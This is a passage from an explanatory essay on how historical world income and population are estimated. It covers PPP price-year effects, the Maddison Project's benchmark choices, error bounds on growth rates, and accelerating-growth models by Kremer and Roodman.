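1. Anything that costs 1 dollar in A in 1990 costs 10 crowns in B, so the PPP rate is 10 crowns to the dollar. B's income of 500 crowns converts to 50 dollars, half of A's.
2. At 1990 prices, A's income in 1850 was worth 20 dollars and B's was worth 100 crowns. Income therefore grew fivefold in both countries.
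3. Dividing both 1990 incomes by five gives 20 dollars for A in 1850 and 10 dollars for B, so B's income was again half of A's.

Comparing the two countries at 1850 prices gives a different answer. The PPP rate was 10 crowns to the dollar then too, so B's 16 crowns convert to 1.60 dollars, or 32% of A's 5 dollars. Both calculations are correct. A's main advantage in 1850 was that its people had five times as much cloth, which was expensive. By 1990 cloth had become cheap, so 1990 prices make that advantage look small. At prices from a year in between, when cloth cost twice as much as grain, B's 1850 income is 40% of A's.

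The price year also affects measured growth within a single country. At 1850 prices, A's income grows 6.8-fold by 1990 instead of fivefold, because cloth, whose output grew fastest, counts for more. Economists call such distortions Gerschenkron effects, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron.

Real comparisons are harder, because relative prices also differ between countries in the same year. Suppose that in 1990 grain cost 5 crowns in B and cloth cost 15. The goods that people in A bought for 100 dollars would then cost 1,300 crowns in B, a rate of 13 crowns to the dollar. The goods that people in B bought would cost 550 crowns in B and 50 dollars in A, a rate of 11. B's income is 42 dollars at the first rate and 50 at the second. Statisticians usually take a geometric average of the two rates, which here gives 46 dollars. Maddison used an older method that tends to overstate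 the incomes of poor countries, according to *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018).

### The Maddison Project's three options

Maddison projected every country's income back from prices in 1990. For 43 countries, which produced almost 80% of world output, he could use price surveys from the World Bank's International Comparison Program or an equivalent. For the other 113, he relied on rougher sources, including estimates of living costs for expatriates and diplomats.

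In 2014 the economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, criticized the Maddison Project for using one year's prices for all of history. He complained that it compared distant times as though differences in living costs had never changed, and that it practically ignored the problem.

One alternative was to start from the 2011 price survey, which was more accurate, but changing the benchmark changes a country's estimated income in every year. Chinese prices rose relative to American ones between 1990 and 2011, so switching to the 2011 benchmark lowers China's estimated income in 2011 by 23%, and back-projection lowers the estimates for all earlier years too. Estimates for oil producers rise instead, because oil was cheap in 1990 and near its peak price in 2011. In a chapter for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden note that back-projecting from 2011 would make Iraq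 the richest country in the world in 1820.

Another option was to use many benchmarks, each for its own date. The Penn World Table, a widely used database of incomes since 1950, already did this with successive price surveys. For their 2018 release, Bolt and colleagues extended the method to earlier periods, using studies that directly compare countries' incomes at a date before 1950. They found such benchmarks for 36 of the 77 countries with pre-1950 income estimates. They wanted to prevent each new survey of modern prices from changing the estimates of nineteenth-century incomes.

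The disadvantage of using many benchmarks is that income levels no longer agree with the growth rates in national accounts. If a country's income was 50% of the American level in one benchmark and 60% in the next, the series must show it growing faster than the United States between them, even if its national accounts do not. Bolt and colleagues therefore published two series, one for comparing countries at a given date and one for measuring growth. In 1872 Swiss income was 67% of the American level in the first and over 150% in the second. They did not try to determine which was closer to the truth.

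Using the wrong series can seriously distort estimates of growth. British income in 1870 was 3,846 dollars in the series for comparing levels and 5,716 in the one for measuring growth, but both give the same figure for 2011. Annual growth over those 141 years is therefore 1.6% in the first series and 1.3% in the second.

In the OECD chapter, Bolt and van Zanden tested all three options. They collected independent comparisons of incomes before 1940 and checked how well each option reproduced those comparisons. They also counted how many incomes fell below subsistence, which they put at 400 dollars in 1990 prices and 694 dollars in 2011 prices.

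| Option | Variation explained in the independent comparisons | Incomes below subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 benchmark | 65% | 184 (1.0%) |
| 2011 benchmark | about 57% | 312 (1.8%) |
| Many benchmarks | about 57% | 386 (2.6%) |

With the 1990 benchmark, most incomes below subsistence belong to countries in civil war, such as Liberia and Afghanistan. A population can survive below subsistence for a year or two, but not for decades. When many benchmarks are used instead, Peru falls below subsistence for much of the nineteenth century and Korea for most of the period covered. Peru's growth series is one of the best available, so Bolt and van Zanden suspect the problem lies in the early price surveys to which the series is linked.

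They attribute the results to a trade-off. The 2011 survey is accurate but distant from the nineteenth century, the surveys of the 1960s and 1970s are closer but crude, and 1990 is a compromise. The advantage of using 1990 is modest, since it still leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and the many-benchmark option did about as well in a second test against indirect estimates of past incomes. Neither test covers the centuries before 1800.

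The 2023 release therefore returned to the 1990 benchmark, but it used the 2011 benchmark for the years after 1990 and added a direct comparison of American and British incomes in 1909 (Bolt and van Zanden 2024, *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*).

### What direct comparisons show

Back-projections can go wrong within a few decades, even in countries with good statistics. In *International Comparisons of Real Product, 1820–1990*, Prados de la Escosura compared incomes in 1950 using several price surveys. Dutch income was 51% of the American level at 1950 prices, but 66% when projected back from 1990. For Britain the figures were 62% and 72%.

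Few earlier years have price surveys, so Prados de la Escosura estimated price levels indirectly. Using data from 1950 to 1990, he measured how a country's price level varied with its income at market exchange rates and other characteristics, such as openness to trade. He then applied that relationship to the nineteenth century. By this method, British income in 1870 was 24% higher than French income, but it was 90% higher in a back-projection from 1990 that used the same national data.

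The gap of 90% looks too large, but the alternative method also calls for caution because it assumes that prices and incomes were related in 1870 as they were after 1950. Its country rankings are also almost identical to those from market exchange rates, with a correlation of 0.98 for 1870. Bolt and colleagues chose not to rely on such estimates because economists do not fully understand how prices and incomes are related, and the relationship may reverse among the poorest countries.

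*Purchasing Power Disparity before 1914* (Lindert 2016) avoids modern prices by dividing each country's average income, in the money of the time, by the local cost of a bare subsistence basket. Every basket provided about 1,942 calories a day from the cheapest local foods, which were mostly rice in Japan and oats, beans and some meat in Britain.

By this measure, India and Japan were further behind Britain than Maddison thought, while America and Australia were further ahead. The Gerschenkron effect can explain why Maddison found a smaller gap between Britain and these Asian countries, since 1990 prices give little weight to the manufactured goods that Britain had in abundance, like the cloth in the example above. But the two methods roughly agree for China in 1840, and Java around 1820 was richer than Maddison implied.

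Direct comparisons also depend heavily on the choice of prices. These are four estimates of Indian income as a share of British income:

| Method | About 1600 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| Back-projection from 1990 | 57% | 17% |
| Historical prices, subsistence basket | 29% | 16% |
| Historical prices, wheat only | 71% | 15% |
| Conversion by silver content | 15% | 15% |

The methods give very similar results for 1870 but differ almost fivefold for 1600. Lindert's basket of nine or ten goods is a better measure than wheat or silver alone, though it still leaves out luxuries, machinery and most services. The few available prices suggest that this omission does not explain the gap. Paper, nails and iron were cheaper relative to wheat in England than in China or India, so a broader basket would probably make Asia look even poorer.

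Economic historians have made more direct comparisons between Britain and the United States than between any other pair of countries, and they still disagree about when Americans became richer:

| Method | When American income passed British income |
|---|---|
| Back-projection from 1990 | About 1900 |
| Back-projection corrected with a comparison for 1907–09 | About 1880 |
| Price levels inferred from modern data | Roughly level from 1820 to 1870, ahead by 1880 |
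| Historical prices, subsistence basket | Late seventeenth century |

The correction comes from a study by Pieter Woltjer, who found American income 26% above British income in 1907–09. Lindert finds that Americans were usually about 30% ahead from the colonial period onwards, apart from a few interruptions such as the Civil War. He also asks why so many English people would have emigrated to a country with much lower incomes. This is suggestive, but migrants may have cared more about the chance to own land than about average income. Comparing incomes by the cost of a basket of staple foods favours America, where food was cheap, but Lindert thinks a broader basket would narrow the lead only slightly.

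Francis (2022), in *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, criticises the 2018 release for using benchmarks selectively. The release followed Marianne Ward and John Devereux's comparisons for 1872 and 1910, in which America pulls ahead after about 1870. But it left out their earlier and more comprehensive estimates, which suggest that Britain was catching up with America between 1830 and 1870 before falling behind again. Francis doubts that anyone can know relative incomes in poorly documented countries if they remain this uncertain for the two best-documented ones. Maddison's date of 1900 is probably too late, but it is unclear how much earlier the change came.

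### New and better goods

In the examples so far, we have assumed that a bolt of cloth was the same product in 1850 as in 1990. But many products have improved enormously, and others did not exist in 1850. The economist William Nordhaus studied this problem in the 1990s by measuring the cost of light.

The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes the experiments. Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood and recorded the brightness of the fire with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil. Light has a natural unit, the lumen-hour, so Nordhaus could compare sources from different periods. One thousand lumen-hours is roughly what a modern light bulb gives off in an hour. These are the results, mostly as Asterisk reports them:

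| Source of light | Lumen-hours per 1,000 Btu of energy | Hours of work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wood fire | – | about 60 |
| Roman oil lamp | 17.5 | – |
| Tallow candle, 1800 | 22 | 5.4 |
| Electric light, 1890 | – | 0.133 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 20,011 | 0.00012 |

The labour needed to buy a given amount of light fell by a factor of 45,000 between 1800 and 1992. Part of the fall reflects higher wages, but the inflation-adjusted price of light also fell to less than a thousandth of its 1800 level, according to Econlib's *William D. Nordhaus*.

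Ordinary price statistics miss most of this improvement because they track the price of lamps and fuel rather than the price of light. If a bulb costs twice as much as the candle it replaces but gives off 100 times as much light, the price of light has fallen by 98%. A statistician who treats the bulb as an expensive candle will instead record a doubling of prices, which overstates inflation and understates real growth.

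Nordhaus then asked how much real wages would have grown if other goods had improved as well. In his low-bias scenario, most goods improved much less than light, while in his high-bias scenario more of them improved at a pace similar to light's. The table shows what each scenario implies for American income, in 2011 dollars, if the usual estimate for 1800 is right and, separately, if the usual estimate for 1992 is right.

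| Scenario | Growth, 1800–1992 | % a year | Income in 1992, taking 1800 as given | Income in 1800, taking 1992 as given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | about 15-fold | 1.4 | $37,000 | $2,500 |
| Low bias | about 40-fold | 1.9 | $102,000 | $930 |
| High bias | about 190-fold | 2.8 | $484,000 | $200 |

Asterisk concludes that neither way of applying the correction is acceptable. An American income of 200 dollars in 1800 would be far below the subsistence line of 694 dollars. The low-bias figure of 930 dollars is less absurd because it is above the line, but the United States was richer than most countries. Applying the low-bias correction to the world average in 1820 would reduce it from 1,174 dollars to about 430, which is also below the line.

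These low numbers do not mean that people were starving, because poor lighting does not reduce the calories in bread. A single index cannot measure both whether people had enough to eat and how many modern comforts they could afford. The high-bias scenario also depends on assuming that many goods have changed as much as light, which is an extreme case, and grain has changed far less.

### Errors that change the growth rate

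Many errors of conversion have no effect on a country's growth rate. If a new price survey lowers Chinese income by 23% in every year, China's growth rate stays the same. Curves fitted to accelerating growth are equally unaffected. Suppose that the growth rate depends on output (Y) as follows:

growth rate = k × Y^B

Here k is a constant and B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly growth rises with size. Multiplying every value of Y by the same number c changes k to k ÷ c^B but does not change B or the date on which the fitted curve reaches infinity. The choice between 1990 and 2011 dollars therefore makes no difference to a forecast if the two series differ only by a constant factor.

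An error that affects some dates more than others does change growth. When Bolt and van Zanden corrected American income to match the comparison for 1907–09, they kept the level in 1950 and adjusted growth between 1908 and 1950. The figures below are in 2011 dollars, with the uncorrected ones from the 2018 release's series for measuring growth:

| American income per head | 1870 | 1910 | 1950 | Growth 1870–1910, % a year | Growth 1910–1950, % a year |
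|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 3,736 | 7,586 | 15,241 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| After the correction | 4,803 | 9,637 | 15,240 | 1.76 | 1.15 |

The correction raised income in 1870 and 1910 by similar proportions, so growth between those years hardly changed. But it cut the growth rate over the next four decades by about a third. Bolt and van Zanden chose to change growth in that period because two world wars and rapid inflation had made its price data unreliable. They leave the question of whether that choice was right to future research.

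A new price survey can change estimated world growth without changing any country's growth rate. Suppose one country's output rises from 100 to 1,000 and another's from 100 to 200, so their combined output grows sixfold. If a new survey halves the second country's output at both dates, the total rises from 150 to 1,100, or 7.3-fold, because the slow-growing country has less weight in it. A world output series therefore depends partly on the benchmark year, even if every national growth rate is correct.

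Scholars estimated some ancient incomes as multiples of subsistence, so their dollar values depend on the value assigned to subsistence. The estimate of 1,116 dollars for Roman Egypt is 1.75 times Maddison's subsistence floor, adjusted for American inflation. But the 2018 release set subsistence at 700 dollars in 2011 prices, and 1.75 times that is 1,225. Using the 700-dollar floor raises the ancient figure by about 10% without changing modern ones, so it lowers estimated growth since then.

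Unmeasured improvements in goods are the largest source of error in these conversions, and they probably make the acceleration of growth look smaller than it was. The candle of 1800 was about 25% more efficient than the Roman lamp, while the fluorescent bulb was about 900 times more efficient than the candle. If other goods followed a similar pattern, correcting for quality would raise estimated growth after 1800 much more than estimated growth before it.

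### Whether GDP has a meaning over such spans

Some critics think no correction can solve the problem. The Maddison Project's figure for Roman Italy is 1,407 dollars, but Asterisk questions what it could mean for a Roman to afford that amount of American goods when most of them had not been invented. Even today, few products are the same everywhere. In 2011 fewer than 10% of rural Malawians had electricity, so comparing their spending with an American household's requires substitutes for much of what Americans buy. The economists Angus Deaton and Alan Heston, quoted in Asterisk, wrote that parts of PPP estimation "are close to being impossible in theory" and that better data would not help.

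GDP also depends on a boundary between households and the market. Economists designed GDP in the 1930s for industrial economies, and it excludes most of the work people do for their own households. Rome had large estates worked by slaves, and it is unclear whether to count these estates as businesses or households. Moving the boundary would change Roman GDP even if production stayed the same.

GDP still allows rough comparisons, because large differences are more reliable than small ones. This is a better defence than Maddison's argument that publishing numbers lets others correct them, which does not help if the quantity itself has no definite meaning. In the two-country example, people in A had more of both goods in 1990 than in 1850, so income rose at any set of prices, and only the size of the increase was in doubt. Similarly, Italians today can afford more of nearly everything that Romans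 bought. The Maddison Project's estimate that they are 26 times richer may be far off, but they would not be poorer at any reasonable set of prices.

The comparison between Roman Italy (1,407 dollars) and modern Malawi (1,190 dollars) has no such support. Malawians can buy medicines and telephones that did not exist in Roman times, and whether these outweigh the Romans' advantages depends on how one values each.

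According to Lindert, prices from the time are the best way to find out how well off people were compared with their contemporaries, while back-projections are better suited to tracking the growth of real output. Growth models are fitted to real output, but the fit also depends on the size of each increase, and a fivefold rise fits a different curve from a 6.8-fold one. Measuring that size is hardest after 1800, when goods changed fastest. Between the year 1 and 1800, most people spent their income on food, cloth and fuel that a Roman would have recognised, so comparing incomes makes more sense, but there is much less evidence to compare.

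## Putting error bounds on levels and growth rates

Italians today are 26 times richer than the Romans were, according to the Maddison Project's figures, and a 30% error in either income estimate would hardly matter to that comparison. An error of the same size could erase or reverse the 25% rise in world income that Maddison estimated between 1000 and 1500. The conclusions a series can support therefore depend on the size of its errors and on how they affect growth rates.

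### What the published ranges mean

HYDE attaches a percentage range to its world population total at every date. These are its main figures, in millions, from *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*:

| Year | Stated range | HYDE's estimate | HYDE's range | Other published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±95% | 4.4 | under 0.01–8.9 | 1–20 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 232 | 58–406 | 170–330 |
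| 1700 | ±25% | 592 | 444–740 | 410–680 |
| 1800 | ±10% | 943 | 802–1,086 | 890–1,000 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 1,643 | 1,561–1,725 | 1,571–1,710 |
| 2000 | ±1% | 6,113 | – | – |

The HYDE team based these ranges partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on its own judgement. It calls values outside the ranges very unlikely but gives no probability. The printed limits don't always match the stated percentages. They correspond to ±100% for 10,000 BCE, the figure Roodman uses, and to ±15% for 1800.

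The range for the year 1 easily covers the other estimates, but the ranges for 10,000 BCE and 1700 do not. For 1900, the totals collected by the U.S. Census Bureau run from 1,550 to 1,762 million and extend beyond HYDE's range at both ends. The upper limit of a ±100% range is only twice the estimate, so a factor is clearer for errors this large. "Within a factor of three" means between a third of the estimate and three times it.

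For income, the Maddison Project labels figures by method instead of giving percentage error bounds. In their OECD chapter, Bolt and van Zanden use similar labels to grade whole regions: 1 for official statistics, 2 for historical research that uses the same sources and methods as official statisticians, 3 for historical research that relies on indirect data, and 4 for estimates based on a range of proxies.

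| Region | 1820 | 1870 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| East Asia | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 4 | 4 | 3 |

No region gets a grade better than 3 for 1820, the date from which many long-run charts start to look reliable. Bolt and van Zanden call the grading subjective. The grades also describe how an estimate was made, which is not quite the same as how accurate it is. Every region gets a 1 from 1950 onwards, including sub-Saharan Africa, although Bolt and van Zanden describe the African figures for those decades as comparatively weak.

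National accountants used to be more willing to put percentages on their errors. Kuznets, Epstein and Jenks (1946), in *Reliability of the Estimates*, sorted the components of American national income between 1919 and 1935 into four classes by their probable maximum error: 5–10%, 11–20%, 21–40% and 41–80%. The three knew the figures best and were grading their own recent work, each independently. They agreed perfectly on railways and telephones, but when they built up the error for farming from its parts, they got 32%, 52% and 9%.

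Feinstein and Thomas (2001), in *A Plea for Errors*, trace this practice to the British statistician Arthur Bowley before the First World War, but it never became standard. In his earlier work on British national income, Feinstein graded the main components and totals for reliability, as did the UK's Central Statistical Office, but neither used a formal procedure to derive a total's error from the errors of its components.

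The conventions also differ in what a range means. A 1921 study of American income gave ranges that had a 50% chance of containing the true value, while Kuznets and his colleagues tried to give the largest likely error. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 50% range of ±10% is equivalent to a 95% range of ±29%, so readers who aren't told the probability can misjudge the margin of error by a factor of nearly three.

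### Which errors cancel

The effect of an error on a growth rate depends on whether it is the same at both dates.

When the errors at two dates are independent, as rounding errors in population figures roughly are, both affect the estimated growth rate. Their effect on the annual rate is smaller over a longer period because they are spread across more years.

A shared error raises or lowers both figures by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the growth rate, as does a change of price year that multiplies a whole series by one number. Some errors are shared over one period but not the next. Maddison relied heavily on his 400-dollar subsistence floor for both the year 1 and the year 1000, so a mistake in it largely cancels between those dates but not afterwards. If a higher floor of 500 dollars raised every income in 1000 by a quarter, the world average would be 566 dollars, the same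 as Maddison's figure for 1500.

A drifting error grows steadily as a series moves away from its starting point. The indirect income estimates that van Zanden and Bolt criticise probably have this problem. For England, the indirect series has growth of 50% between 1250 and 1820, and the output series has 150%. If both work backwards from the same income in 1820, the indirect series puts income in 1250 two-thirds higher. This is a bias of about 0.09 percentage points a year in the growth rate, and a longer series of the same kind would not reduce it.

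Fitting a trend through every year of a series, as van Zanden and Bolt recommend, reduces the effect of independent errors but not the effect of drift. Their trend for England and Britain from 1270 to 1822 is 0.168% a year, with a standard error of 0.003 points. The gap between the two methods is about 26 times that standard error. The standard error measures how far the yearly figures scatter around the line, so it would be just as small if the line had the wrong slope.

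### From levels to growth rates

Suppose the typical errors at the start and end of a period are h₀ and h₁, as fractions of the true values, and the correlation between them is ρ. Over T years, the typical error in annual growth is approximately:

√(h₀² + h₁² − 2ρh₀h₁) ÷ T

If the errors are independent and equally large, this becomes h√2 ÷ T. If they are equally large and perfectly shared, it is zero.

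Maddison's final figures put world income per head at 453 dollars in 1000 and 566 in 1500, which implies growth of 0.045% a year. Nobody has published error margins for these figures. If each had an independent error of, for illustration, 30%, the error in the growth rate would be 0.30 × √2 ÷ 500, or 0.085 percentage points a year. That is nearly twice the growth rate, and gives a range from a decline of 0.04% a year to growth of 0.13%.

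The estimate is still some evidence that income rose. If 30% is one standard error and errors are normally distributed, the chance that it rose is about 70%. If 30% is a 95% range, the chance is about 85%. To rule out zero growth at the 95% level, each figure would need a standard error of about 8% or less. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the uncertainty in annual growth to 0.06 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.9 to 0.03. Some correlation is likely, since both figures come from one author using similar assumptions, but nobody has measured it.

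Measuring growth over a long period greatly reduces the error in the average rate. In HYDE, world population grows from 4.4 million in 10,000 BCE to 232 million in the year 1, or by 0.040% a year. Even if each figure could be wrong by a factor of three, the uncertainty in that average is only about 0.016 percentage points. But the average doesn't show when the growth happened, which anyone fitting a curve needs to know.

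Acceleration is harder to measure than growth because the middle date counts twice. An overestimate for the year 1000 raises growth before that date and lowers it afterwards. With three independent errors, the uncertainty in the change between two growth rates is:

√[(h₀ ÷ T₁)² + h₁²(1 ÷ T₁ + 1 ÷ T₂)² + (h₂ ÷ T₂)²]

Here h₁ is the error at the middle date, and T₁ and T₂ are the lengths of the two periods. In Maddison's figures, income per head fell by 0.003% a year between AD 1 and 1000 and rose by 0.045% a year afterwards, so growth rose by 0.048 percentage points. With 30% errors at all three dates, the uncertainty in that change is 0.11 points. De Long's estimates, in which income grows faster before 1000 than after it, are well within that margin.

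### Combining population and income

When statisticians add up the parts of an economy, independent errors partly offset each other, so the error in the total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the error in the total is their sum. Feinstein and Thomas calculate that the error in Kuznets's total for 1929–35 is 18.6% if the errors of its components are perfectly correlated, but 6.1% if they are independent. They think the true error was almost certainly below 10%, since Kuznets drew on many different sources.

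World output is population times income per head, and the same rule applies approximately to their percentage errors. The table below uses HYDE's ranges for population, interpolated to the years 1000 and 1500, and the illustrative 30% for income. It assumes that these are the same kind of range and that all errors are independent.

| | Error in 1000 | Error in 1500 | Growth, % a year | Uncertainty in growth |
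|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 46% | 31% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Income per head | 30% | 30% | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| World output | 55% | 43% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

A calculation like this also shows where more research would help most. Halving the income error for the year 1000 would reduce the error in output from 55% to 48%, while halving the population error would reduce it to 38%.

Whether errors in population and income per head are independent depends on how scholars estimated income. If they estimated a country's output from production records and divided it by population, an overestimate of population makes income per head too low by the same factor, and multiplying the two cancels the error. If they instead assumed a figure for income per head, any error in population carries over in full to total output. If they calculated income per head from population, as in De Long's series and parts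 of Roodman's, an overestimate of population can also raise the estimate of income per head.

Correlated errors in population and income are a particular worry for early dates because of the circularity that Guinnane described to the Long Now Foundation. If the two errors were perfectly correlated in the example above, the uncertainty in output growth would rise from 0.14 to 0.19 points, which is more than the growth rate.

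### Checking stated errors against revisions

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, points out that nobody ever observes the total error in a GDP estimate. In a 2005 study, it therefore judged the reliability of its figures for 1983–2002 by the size of later revisions. Checking historical estimates in the same way suggests that experts are often too confident.

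After grading the components of their estimates, Kuznets and colleagues compared their results with other estimates and with tests of their methods for filling gaps. They concluded that all three of them had underestimated their errors, and raised every error margin by half.

Estimates for earlier periods have sometimes moved much further:

| Income per head | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Change |
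|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 1500 (1990 dollars) | 771 | 1,200 or more | at least +56% |
| United States, 1870 (2011 dollars) | 3,736 | 4,803 | +29% |
| Byzantium, about 1000 (1990 dollars) | 680 | 600 | −12% |

The estimate for Byzantium changed the least, but it is the clearest case of a later estimate falling outside a stated range. Branko Milanovic had given a range of 640 to 720 dollars, or about ±6%, which is narrower than most of the margins Kuznets and colleagues gave for American industries in the 1920s and 1930s. The 2013 update by Bolt and van Zanden gives 600 dollars for the same date.

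Even a 30% margin around Maddison's figure of 771 dollars for Western Europe in 1500 would have reached only about 1,000 dollars. Spain, the poorest of the six countries with new estimates, was above his regional average. If Western Europe had about an eighth of the world's people in 1500, raising its income from 771 to 1,200 dollars lifts the world average from 566 to about 620. Estimated world growth between 1000 and 1500 then rises by 40%, from 0.045% to 0.063% a year, provided the figure for 1000 stays the same.

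Estimates with a high grade can still undergo large revisions. East Asia has a grade of 1 for 1950, but Harry Wu's reconstruction generally puts Chinese growth since then below the official figures. Projecting back from a later income level at these slower rates substantially raises China's estimated income in the 1950s.

At the other end of the scale, a grade of 4 can mean that even the direction of change is unknown. The two conflicting reconstructions of income in Sierra Leone give nearly the same figure for 1950, but their figures for 1870 differ by a factor of 4.6, which accounts for almost all of the difference between their growth rates.

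Revisions are an imperfect test of accuracy, because an old estimate and its replacement can share the same mistake. Scholars also revise the figures for which new records turn up, and before 1800 those figures are mostly European. A lack of revisions is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, and existing revisions probably understate the typical error.

### What the estimates can establish in each period

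The table below applies these rules to Maddison's growth rates for world output. It uses HYDE's population ranges and assumes income errors of 30% up to 1820, 10% in 1950 and 5% in 2001. The first row covers population only and allows for a threefold error at each end. The table treats all errors as independent, so the true uncertainty could be larger if there is drift or smaller if errors are shared.

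On these assumptions, the speed-up after 1820 is the only one before 1950 that clearly exceeds its margin of error. Growth rose by about 1.25 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.4. The estimated speed-ups after 1000 and 1500 were 0.14 and 0.17 points, with uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.27. They may well have happened, but these figures alone are not enough to establish them. Testing whether a curve fitted to all the dates at once does better would require refitting it with altered data.

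| Period | Level | Direction of change | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Population to an order of magnitude; income assumed | Population rose; income unknown | 0.04 ± 0.02 (population only) |
| 1–1000 | Population within about a factor of two; income mostly assumed | Unclear for both | 0.01 ± 0.10 |
| 1000–1500 | Population within 30–45%; income estimates for only a few places | Population probably rose; income more likely rose than fell | 0.15 ± 0.14 |
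| 1500–1820 | Population within 15–30%; income often indirect or assumed | Population rose; income rose around the North Sea, less certain elsewhere | 0.32 ± 0.17 |
| 1820–1950 | Population within about 15%, improving to 3%; income moderate to poor outside the richest countries | Both rose worldwide; income unclear in much of Africa | 1.6 ± 0.3 |
| 1950–2001 | Population within a few per cent; income from official statistics of uneven quality | Both rose worldwide | 3.9 ± 0.2 |

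## Fitting accelerating and step-change curves

Fitting one curve to all the dates can use more of the evidence than comparing one period with the next, but it requires choosing the curve's shape first. Some economists draw a smooth acceleration from the start of farming to the present, while others see a few eras of steady growth or a single transition around the Industrial Revolution.

### An equation that reaches infinity

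The smooth version makes the growth rate depend on size:

g = s × y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy or population, s is a constant and B is again the scale exponent. Doubling y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the growth rate stays the same if B is 0 and doubles if B is 1.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough value for B. The table uses Roodman's world series, and size is the geometric mean of output in the first and last years of each period.

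| Period | Output, billion 1990 dollars | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 11 | 0.039 |
| 1500–1820 | 451 | 0.31 |
| 1950–2019 | 19,800 | 3.9 |

Between the first two rows, output rises 40-fold and the growth rate eightfold, which requires a B of about 0.56 (40^0.56 is roughly 8). Between the last two rows, B is about 0.67.

An economy growing at rate g adds g × y a year, so y changes at a rate of s × y^(1+B). To solve this equation, it helps to track y^(−B), which gets smaller as the economy grows. By the chain rule it changes at a rate of −B × y^(−B−1) × s × y^(1+B), which simplifies to −sB. It therefore falls by the same amount every year:

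y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

Here y₀ is today's size and t is the number of years from now. Solving for y gives:

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

Anything that falls by a fixed amount every year eventually reaches zero, and y^(−B) can reach zero only if y is infinite. That happens after y₀^(−B) ÷ (sB) years. Because today's growth rate is g = s × y₀^B, the time left is:

1 ÷ (B × g)

With growth of 3% a year and a B of 0.55, the time left is 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9.

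The same derivation works for any B above zero. A smaller B only postpones the date when output becomes infinite. If growth is now 3% a year, that date is 33 years away when B is 1 and 333 years away when B is 0.1. AI Impacts puts B between 0.5 and 0.75 and calculates that an economy growing by 1% a year would reach infinity in about 200 years, which is the result when B is 0.5.

Not every model of acceleration leads to this equation. In a model the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, growth depends on the logarithms of population and technology. Roodman points out that this produces doubly exponential growth, which has no singularity.

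### Kremer's theory of people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the equation an economic explanation. In its simplest form, the theory has four steps:

1. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because land is fixed. Income per head is therefore A × p^(α−1), which falls as population grows.
2. Population adjusts immediately to keep income per head at a fixed Malthusian level. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology raises population by about 3%.
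3. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more to make if more people use it. Technology therefore grows at a rate of r × p, where r is the research productivity of one person.
4. Combining these steps, population grows at a rate of r × p ÷ (1 − α). The growth rate is proportional to population, so B is 1.

The third step is the least secure. Kremer discusses an alternative from the economist Charles Jones, in which an invention can add a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. In that case B equals α, or about 2/3. The theory therefore predicts acceleration, but the strength of that acceleration depends on how much each invention is assumed to add.

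Kremer did not expect population to become infinite. In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to new technology, so incomes gradually rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children and population growth slows.

To test the theory, Kremer used world population estimates going back to one million BC. He fitted the equation growth = constant + K × p^B by nonlinear least squares, which finds the values that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual growth. These are the results:

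| Data through | Weighting of periods | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Longer periods count for more | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 1980 | Longer periods count for more | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1960 | All count equally | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1980 | All count equally | 1.43 | 0.12 |

Kremer included the runs that stop in 1960 because falling fertility may have affected the later data. All four estimates are far above zero, but they differ by more than their standard errors suggest. Kremer advised treating them cautiously because a wide range of values for B fit almost equally well.

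Kremer also found evidence that depends less on population series. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the places with the most land, and so the most people, should have advanced furthest. By 1500 their technology ranked in exact order of land area, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The five places would rank in this order by chance with a probability of 1 in 120.

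A larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain the ranking instead. The theory predicts population densities less well. When Kremer set its parameters to match the Old World in 1500, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate he used.

### Roodman's random-growth model

Roodman extended this approach from population to total output. He argues that over the long run, technology, capital, population and education all grow through reinvested output. Such an economy almost never settles into steady growth. Standard growth models produce steady growth only by assuming that something, such as technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Economies in Roodman's theory can also decline. In two simulations that started with almost identical amounts of technology, capital and education (0.03117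 and 0.03107), the first economy grew explosively and the second shrank.

Roodman posted the paper on arXiv in May 2026, but its text dates from June 2020 and its data end in 2019.

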